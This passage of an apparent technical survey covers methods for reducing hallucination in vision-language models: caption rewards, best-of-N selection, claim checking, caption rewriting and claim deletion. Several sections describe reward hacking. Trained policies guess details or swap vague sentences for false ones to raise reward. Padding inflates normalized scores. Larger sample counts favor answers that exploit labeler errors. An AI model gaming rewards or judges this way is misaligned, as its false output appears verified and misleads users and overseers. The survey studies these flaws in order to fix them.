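$$R_{\text{cov}} = \frac{1}{W}\sum_i w_i\,(\text{supported}_i - 0.5\,\text{contradicted}_i)$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of reference claim $i$, $W$ is the sum of the weights, and each label is 1 if it applies and 0 otherwise. An omitted claim adds nothing. The reward also includes a bonus for supported fine details in the middle and penalties for vague sentences in the last quarter and for excessive length.

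The model no longer benefits from omitting details, but it can benefit from guessing. A correct statement about a reference claim adds 1 to the reward and a contradiction subtracts 0.5, so mentioning a detail raises the expected reward whenever it has more than a one-in-three chance of being right. The formula doesn't penalize errors about things the reference doesn't mention, and unlike the rewards in *ClaimDiff-RL* and *VCap*, it includes no check against the image that could catch them.

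Yang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *CapRL++*, reward captions for being useful instead of checking their claims. A language model that can't see the image reads the caption and answers multiple-choice questions about the picture, and its accuracy is the main part of the reward. Omitting a detail or inventing an object, such as a clock, can lower this accuracy only if it affects the answer to a question. Hu and colleagues compared a model trained with their own reward to one trained with CapRL, the earlier version of this method. All models in the table are based on Qwen3-VL-4B, and the shares aren't weighted by claim type.

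| Training | Extra contradictions in the middle | Last quarter: supported | Last quarter: contradicted | Last quarter: unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 9.6 points | 29.0% | 29.8% | 41.2% |
| CapRL | 12.5 points | 39.5% | 28.3% | 32.2% |
| PAGER | 3.6 points | 43.6% | 23.5% | 32.9% |

The second column compares the middle of the caption with the first quarter. The usefulness reward increased supported detail near the end but hardly reduced contradictions there. PAGER increased supported detail and reduced contradictions, but on one set of images its captions grew from an average of 257 tokens before training to 412 after. CapRL had a higher combined score for precision and coverage on that set (0.552 against PAGER's 0.526).

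The separate terms for position also seem useful. When Hu and colleagues replaced them with a reward that grew toward the end of the caption, unmatched sentences in the last quarter fell to 30.7%, but contradictions rose from 23.5% to 29.1%. The policy apparently replaced some vague sentences with false details.

PAGER uses an open but text-only judge, Qwen3-8B, which compares the caption with claims from the reference and never receives the image. On 347 judgments, the judge had a Cohen's kappa of 0.89 with human labels supplied by PAGER's authors, close to the 0.94 between annotators.

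Hu and colleagues also had two volunteers compare the judge's verdicts with the images. The volunteers confirmed 142 of 150 claims from the trained model's captions that the judge had marked as supported. Of 150 sentences from the six original models that the judge had marked as contradicted, 139 conflicted with the image, three were correct but conflicted with the reference, and eight were ambiguous. This is good evidence that a small open model can compare texts reliably when it has a detailed description, but RLAIF-V's labeler must check claims without one, which is harder.

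### Errors that remain after training

As captions improve, their remaining errors may become harder to detect. In the *ClaimDiff-RL* evaluation, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 counted hallucinations in the same captions. Their counts correlated at 0.65 for the fine-tuned model, but at only 0.45 after training with the relative reward and 0.46 with the actor-only reward. *ClaimDiff-RL* attributes the drop to subtler errors.

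The lower agreement could have other causes. Correlations tend to fall when most captions have few errors, because the error counts vary less. Training also used Gemini's verdicts, so it may have removed the errors that Gemini detects and left those it misses. GPT-5.2 would still detect some of the remaining errors, which would lower the agreement.

Evaluating with a judge that wasn't used in training offers some protection against this. Hu and colleagues repeated their evaluation with DeepSeek-V3.2, an open model they had not used in training, and the results supported their main comparison. But DeepSeek also judged captions against the reference, so both judges could miss an error about something the reference doesn't cover.

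*More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* found that people often miss plausible errors, so human checks don't fully solve the problem either. If training removes obvious errors first, human readers may count fewer errors partly because the remaining ones are harder to notice. Annotators who check each claim separately against a detailed image description are more likely to find these errors than readers who judge the caption as a whole.

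## Choosing among sampled answers at inference time

Developers can also reduce hallucination without further training by using more computation on each question. The model can write several answers and return the best one (best-of-N selection), or a program can check a single answer before the user reads it. Best-of-N selection made both RLAIF-V models somewhat more truthful, though most of the individual gains could be due to chance. Deleting the claims this program rejects can remove most hallucinations, but it also removes correct details.

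A program can check the claims in every sampled answer and return the one with the fewest rejected claims. It can instead score whole answers with a reward that a model learned from earlier claim checks, as RLAIF-V does. It can also check a single answer and delete or rewrite the rejected claims.

### RLAIF-V's learned reward

Yu and colleagues score finished answers with the reward implicit in DPO, which is $\beta$ times the log-ratio $\rho$ between the trained policy and the reference model. For an answer $y$ with $T$ tokens (words or parts of words), the log-ratio is a sum over the tokens:

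$$r(y) = \beta\,\rho(y), \qquad \rho(y) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})\big],$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before $y_t$, and the formula leaves out the image and prompt for brevity. The score is high if training made the answer more probable. The word "clock" in a description of a kitchen may be likely under both models, in which case it adds almost nothing. If training made the policy less ready to mention clocks it can't see, the word lowers the score.

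Because the reward is a sum, it depends on length. When most tokens have slightly negative log-ratios, longer answers collect more of them and score lower. Yu and colleagues therefore divide by the number of tokens:

$$r_{\text{norm}}(y) = \frac{\beta\,\rho(y)}{T}$$

Suppose one answer has 40 tokens and a total log-ratio of −4, and another has 80 tokens and a total of −6. With $\beta = 0.1$, the raw scores are −0.4 and −0.6, so the shorter answer ranks higher. But the normalized scores are −0.010 and −0.0075, which puts the longer answer first.

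Yu and colleagues measured the effect by choosing among 64 answers from LLaVA 1.5 7B with RLAIF-V 12B's reward. On average, the chosen answers were 7.7 words shorter than ordinary samples with the raw reward and 3.9 words longer with the normalized reward. Normalization therefore replaced a bias toward short answers with a smaller bias toward long ones. It also lets padding raise an answer's score when log-ratios are negative. If the 40-token answer gained 40 filler tokens with log-ratios of 0, its normalized score would rise to −0.005 and it would be chosen.

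The bias may be different when a trained model chooses among its own answers. Its average log-ratio is then the KL divergence between the two models, which is never negative. The log-ratio is therefore positive on average, and the raw reward could favor long answers. The best-of-N results for the two RLAIF-V models come from this setting, with 32 samples for the 7B model and 16 for the 12B model to keep evaluation manageable.

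| Measure | RLAIF-V 7B | Best of 32 | RLAIF-V 12B | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Lower is better* | | | | |
| Object HalBench, responses | 10.5% | 6.8% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Object HalBench, mentions | 5.2% | 3.8% | 2.9% | 2.6% |
| MHumanEval | 44.5% | 39.7% | 35.6% | 29.5% |
| MMHal-Bench | 32.3% | 28.1% | 32.3% | 26.0% |
| *Higher is better* | | | | |
| RefoMB, trustworthiness | 47.2% | 55.7% | 58.1% | 62.9% |
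| RefoMB, overall | 22.5% | 24.4% | 28.3% | 30.3% |

Of the 146 answers on MHumanEval, selection reduced the number with a hallucination by 7 for the smaller model and 9 for the larger. Either change could be due to chance, as could each of the other gains. But no score got worse for either model, which is better evidence that selection helps than any single gain. The overall win rates rose by only about 2 points, so GPT-4V's answers still won by a wide margin in GPT-4's judgments.

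Selection also widened RLAIF-V 12B's lead over GPT-4V on MHumanEval from 10.3 to 16.4 points, which is more than chance would explain. However, this compares the best of 16 answers with a single answer from GPT-4V.

RLAIF-V 12B's reward also lowered object hallucination when it was used to choose among answers from other models, LLaVA 1.5 7B and Qwen-VL-Chat. This worked significantly better than choosing the answer with the lowest perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a model. Yu and colleagues computed perplexity with both RLAIF-V 12B and the original OmniLMM. Choosing by perplexity favors answers that mention a clock in a kitchen if the word is likely there, whether or not the image shows one. The reward's log-ratio largely cancels this bias toward likely words.

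### Reranking step-by-step reasoning

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (*Improve Vision Language Model Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, 2024) tested whether a reward learned from RLAIF-V's data can also be used to identify correct reasoning. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter LLaVA-NeXT model on worked solutions from GPT-4o. They then trained two copies of it with DPO, one on 80,000 RLAIF-V pairs and the other on 64,800 pairs of the model's own solutions, in which the preferred solution reached the right answer. As the reward for a solution, they used the log-ratio of its probability under the DPO-trained copy to its probability under the fine-tuned model, without dividing by length.

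The table shows results for the copy trained on RLAIF-V pairs. Weighted voting adds up the rewards of all solutions that reach the same final answer and picks the answer with the highest total.

| Test | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training | Did the reward help choose among solutions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-OKVQA (everyday knowledge) | 86.2% | 86.7% | Yes |
| ChartQA (charts) | 83.0% | 83.0% | With best-of-N, but not with weighted voting |
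| MathVista (mathematics) | 50.6% | 50.8% | No clear gain |
| MMMU (college subjects) | 40.1% | 42.3% | No |

The copy trained on reasoning pairs improved selection on all four tests. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the RLAIF-V copy failed on MMMU because its training images come mainly from COCO. Another likely reason is that RLAIF-V's labels concern single facts, not whether a conclusion follows from them. For example, a model can read every number on a chart correctly and then subtract the wrong two.

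Zhang and colleagues also give examples in which the log-ratio falls sharply at an error, such as "Lamb" on a chart being misread as "Beef". A few chosen examples don't show how reliably the reward locates errors.

### Checking the claims in sampled answers

The simplest way to choose among N answers using claim checks would be to count the rejected claims in each. Two papers from 2026 test more elaborate methods on questions with a known correct answer.

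*Best-of-Evidence* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) addresses cases where a program can check only some of the claims. For example, it may be able to check which organ a medical scan shows but not the diagnosis. The method collects the claims from 16 answers and records whether each answer asserts, denies or doesn't address each claim. It can do only limited checking, so it prioritizes the checks most likely to change which answer it chooses. One verdict can raise the score of every answer that agrees with it and lower the scores of those that disagree.

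In theory, sharing checks in this way can save a lot of work. If 64 answers cover every combination of six yes/no claims, which real answers rarely do, six checks are enough to find the correct one. Checking whole answers one at a time would take 60 checks for a success rate above 95%.

On four medical datasets, the method was only 0.26 to 0.58 percentage points more accurate than choosing the most common answer. For two of them, the 95% interval for the gain includes zero. Checks chosen at random did clearly worse on only one dataset. The estimates of each check type's usefulness also came from the test questions, so even these gains may be overstated.

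Weak checks were one reason for the small gains. Zhang and colleagues describe how well a check separates good answers from bad ones with an index $\kappa$, where 0.5 means not at all. A verdict changes the log-odds of an answer's score by

$$\log \frac{\kappa}{1-\kappa}$$

On the VQA-Med dataset, $\kappa$ was 0.54 when the checking model judged single claims and 0.72 when it judged whole answers, which gives changes of about 0.16 and 0.92. In RLAIF-V, by contrast, claim checks worked better than whole-response scores. The claims may explain the difference, since an answer can name the right organ and type of scan but still get the diagnosis wrong.

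The other limit was that some questions had no correct answer among the samples. On MedXpertQA-MM, the most common answer was wrong for 1,333 of 2,000 questions, and for 706 of these, none of the 16 sampled answers was right.

Wang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding the Score*, check the visual facts behind each step of a solution. The model that writes the solution also states what each step takes from the image, such as "the radius is 2". A second model reads the image once and lists its numbers, shapes and relations. A program compares each stated fact with this list, which gives a support score $p_j$ between 0 and 1, and combines the $M$ scores into a reliability score:

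$$r = \Big(\prod_{j=1}^{M} p_j\Big)^{1/M}$$

The full formula adds a small constant to each $p_j$. With support scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.05, $r$ is 0.34, while the ordinary average is 0.62. One misread fact can therefore make the whole solution count as unreliable. When $r$ is low, the program moves the scores of all steps that depend on the image toward neutral.

The next table gives average accuracy over six reasoning benchmarks when a verifier picks the best of eight solutions. These plain averages differ from the overall scores in the paper. VisualPRM is an earlier verifier that scores reasoning steps without separately checking the visual facts.

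| Model writing the solutions | One solution | Best of 8, VisualPRM | Best of 8, with visual fact checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5 8B | 36.7% | 45.1% | 46.4% |
| InternVL2.5 26B | 41.1% | 49.6% | 50.5% |
| InternVL2.5 38B | 48.5% | 54.1% | 58.3% |

The gains over a single solution look much larger than those in *Best-of-Evidence*, but that paper used majority voting, a harder baseline. The two verifiers also differ in their training, so the last column doesn't isolate the effect of the fact checks. A separate test of how well the verifier labels steps gives clearer evidence. The verifier's F1 was 67.5 with the extracted facts, 62.1 without them and 59.8 with scrambled facts, so wrong facts were worse than none. Wang and colleagues note that the writing model can also fail to report a fact that a step depends on, which leaves nothing to check.

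### Rewriting captions after checking them

*Toward Robust Hyper-Detailed Image Captioning* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) introduced CapMAS, which corrects a caption instead of choosing among several. In the experiments, a language model first merges five captions of an image into one and splits the merged caption into claims. A vision-language model judges each claim true or false, and the language model then rewrites the caption without the rejected claims.

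CapMAS rejects more claims than RLAIF-V would. Its usual setting accepts a claim only if the probability of "True" exceeds that of "False" by at least 0.37. If the two probabilities add up to 1, "True" needs a probability of about 0.68, compared with 0.5 under RLAIF-V's rule.

Lee and colleagues justify separate checks with a test on objects in long captions by LLaVA-NeXT. Asking the model about each object on its own gave an AUROC of 81.4, compared with 73.5 for counting how often the object appeared in 40 other captions, 61.5 for an object detector, and 57.5 for the model's confidence while writing. The detector did much worse than the vision-language model on the same objects, though other detectors might do better.

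The next table shows the effect on captions. Factuality is the share of claims that GPT-4o judges true based on the image and a human-written caption. Coverage is the share of questions about the image that a language model can answer from the caption alone.

| Caption writer | Checker | Required margin | Factuality | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | None | – | 59.9 | 47.9 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | Itself | 0.37 | 72.2 | 46.9 |
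| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | Itself | 0.74 | 76.8 | 40.0 |
| GPT-4V | None | – | 77.1 | 53.5 |
| GPT-4V | LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 0.37 | 83.3 | 50.8 |
| GPT-4V | InternVL-Chat-V1.5 | 0.37 | 82.1 | 53.5 |

At the usual setting, LLaVA-NeXT 7B improved its own captions with little loss of coverage. It also made GPT-4V's captions more accurate, but coverage fell because LLaVA-NeXT rejected details that only GPT-4V had recognized. The stronger InternVL model avoided this loss. When GPT-4V revised its own captions three times without separate claim checks, factuality fell from 77.1 to 69.8, so extra computation doesn't help by itself. The gains are more informative than the absolute scores, because GPT-4o accepted only 62.8% of the claims in human-written captions.

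*A Glance Is All You Need* (Jain, Barkur and colleagues, 2026) shows that training can match CapMAS at a fraction of the running time. Its method, SimLoss, trains a model so that its internal representation of a picture is closer to a separate model's representation of that picture than to the separate model's representations of other pictures. It uses no claim checks or reference captions. All three methods in the table use 7-billion-parameter Qwen models. Precision and recall follow Lee and colleagues' definitions of factuality and coverage.

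| Method | Precision | Recall | Average words | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary caption | 78.8% | 60.0% | 348 | 8.7 |
| CapMAS | 84.7% | 60.0% | 190 | 115.3 |
| SimLoss | 84.9% | 59.9% | 115 | 5.8 |

SimLoss was about 20 times as fast as CapMAS, partly because its captions are shorter. The ordinary captions were three times as long but had nearly the same recall. The extra words may have added little, or the questions may have been too coarse to detect what the shorter captions left out.

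### Deleting claims

A program that deletes claims needs a cut-off, and Atabuzzaman and colleagues choose theirs so that it comes with a statistical guarantee. They score each claim by $p_{\text{yes}}/(p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}})$ and keep it if the score reaches a threshold. To set the threshold, they use $n = 400$ responses with labeled claims. For each possible threshold, they calculate $\hat R$, the share of false claims among those kept, averaged over responses. They then take the lowest threshold for which

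$$\hat R + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} \le \alpha$$

With a target of $\alpha = 0.10$ and $\delta = 0.10$, the square root is 0.054, so the measured error rate must be at most 4.6%. But with up to 20,000 possible thresholds, one could pass by luck. Allowing for this raises the upper bound on the average error rate for new responses from 10% to 17%, which holds with a probability of at least 90%.

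The measured error rates were much lower, but responses that lost all their claims counted as having no errors. For LLaVA 1.5 on COCO images, the error rate was 5.4%, and 25% of responses lost every claim. Among responses that kept at least one claim, the error rate was about 7.2%. The filter also deleted many true claims. Only 41% of the claims it deleted from LLaVA 1.5's responses were false, and only 12% of the claims it deleted from Qwen3-VL 8B's responses were false.

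The guarantee holds only for the same model and kind of data, and only relative to the labels, most of which came from GPT models. If developers set the threshold on ordinary responses, the guarantee would not hold for best-of-N selection, because selected responses have a different mix of errors. Developers would have to set the threshold again using selected responses.

*CLOSE* (Wang and Lai, 2026) intervenes while the model is still writing. When a caption first names an object, a program prompts the same model to check whether the object is in the image. It combines the reply with a score from a small classifier that reads the model's internal states and needs no human labels. If the object ranks among the riskiest mentions, the program returns to just before the word, bans the object's names and lets the model continue. Developers choose what share of mentions to refuse. The table shows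 results for LLaVA 1.5 7B on 500 COCO images, where the original captions named 1,232 real objects.

| Share refused | Hallucinated objects | Real objects lost | Captions with a hallucinated object |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 431 | 0 | 50.0% |
| 20% | 183 | 50 | 29.2% |
| 30% | 92 | 144 | 16.2% |
| 40% | 35 | 276 | 6.6% |
| 50% | 19 | 412 | 3.6% |

Refusing 20% of mentions removed about five hallucinated objects for every real one lost. Raising the refusal rate from 40% to 50% removed only 16 more hallucinated objects but also removed 136 more real ones. On AMBER, refusing half of the mentions lowered the share of captions with a hallucination from 36.0% to 1.8%, while coverage fell from 51.7% to 35.5%.

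For Qwen3-VL 8B, refusing 20% of mentions lowered the number of hallucinated objects on COCO from 440 to 192 but also removed 47 real objects. Wang and Lai found that 127 of the original 440 were counting errors by the CHAIR program, such as treating the color orange as a fruit. Without such errors, the number fell from 313 to 67.

### The cost of checking

Checking $N$ answers with $m$ claims each takes $N \times m$ labeler calls, in addition to writing the answers and splitting them into claims. Jain and colleagues counted an average of about 29 claims per CapMAS caption. Captions of that length would require roughly the following computation.

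| Method | Checks per question | With 16 answers | With 32 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every claim in every answer | $N \times m$ short questions | 464 | 928 |
| Learned reward | $2N$ readings of a whole answer | 32 | 64 |
| Check and correct one answer | $m$ short questions | 29 | 29 |

The learned reward requires running each answer through both the trained model and the reference model, but not splitting it into claims. Checking every claim takes 464 calls per question, so about 2,800 questions would require as many checks as the estimated 1.28 million in RLAIF-V's training. Training therefore takes much less compute for a model that many people use, while direct checks make more sense for a few important answers.

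Several shortcuts reduce the computation that checking requires. Sampled answers repeat many claims, so a program can check each distinct claim once, as *Best-of-Evidence* does. Wang, Guan and colleagues extract the visual facts once and reuse them for every solution. CLOSE reuses the model's processing of the image for each question about an object, and took only 7% to 20% longer than ordinary captioning on COCO.

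### When more samples make the choice worse

A larger $N$ gives the model more chances to write a good answer, but also a bad one that the labeler rates highly. Suppose the labeler accepts an invented clock and wrongly rejects a correct count of people in a crowd. Of the sampled answers, 30% are accurate and include the count, so each has one rejected claim. Another 2% leave out the count and mention the clock, so they have no rejected claims. The other 68% have at least two. The table shows which answer the program picks if it chooses the one with the fewest rejected claims.

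| Number of samples | Accurate answer wins | Answer with the clock wins | Another answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 2% | 68% |
| 4 | 71% | 8% | 21% |
| 8 | 81% | 15% | 5% |
| 16 | 72% | 28% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 27% | 73% | 0% |

At first, more samples help because they usually include an accurate answer. Beyond a certain point, they mainly make it more likely that an answer scores well because of the labeler's mistakes. A learned reward can have the same problem if its training labels contain these mistakes.

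Wang and Lai come closest to measuring such mistakes on images. Across two models and two datasets, the models confirmed 38% to 56% of their own hallucinated objects when asked about them separately. The classifier in CLOSE ranked 68% to 82% of the hallucinated objects that the models had confidently confirmed among the riskiest 35% of mentions, compared with only 17% to 29% of the real objects they had confirmed. Combining separate questions with such a classifier should therefore make the labeler harder to exploit, because the two checks have different weaknesses.

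These figures don't show whether the problem grows with $N$. Choosing among answers about images can do harm, since an ordinary reward model lowered the scores of two of the three models in the VL-GenRM test. However, that test used only 16 samples. Yu and colleagues report continued improvement on Object HalBench in experiments with up to 64 samples, but that benchmark counts only common objects, so it would not show whether the chosen answers had become vaguer or had more errors of other kinds.
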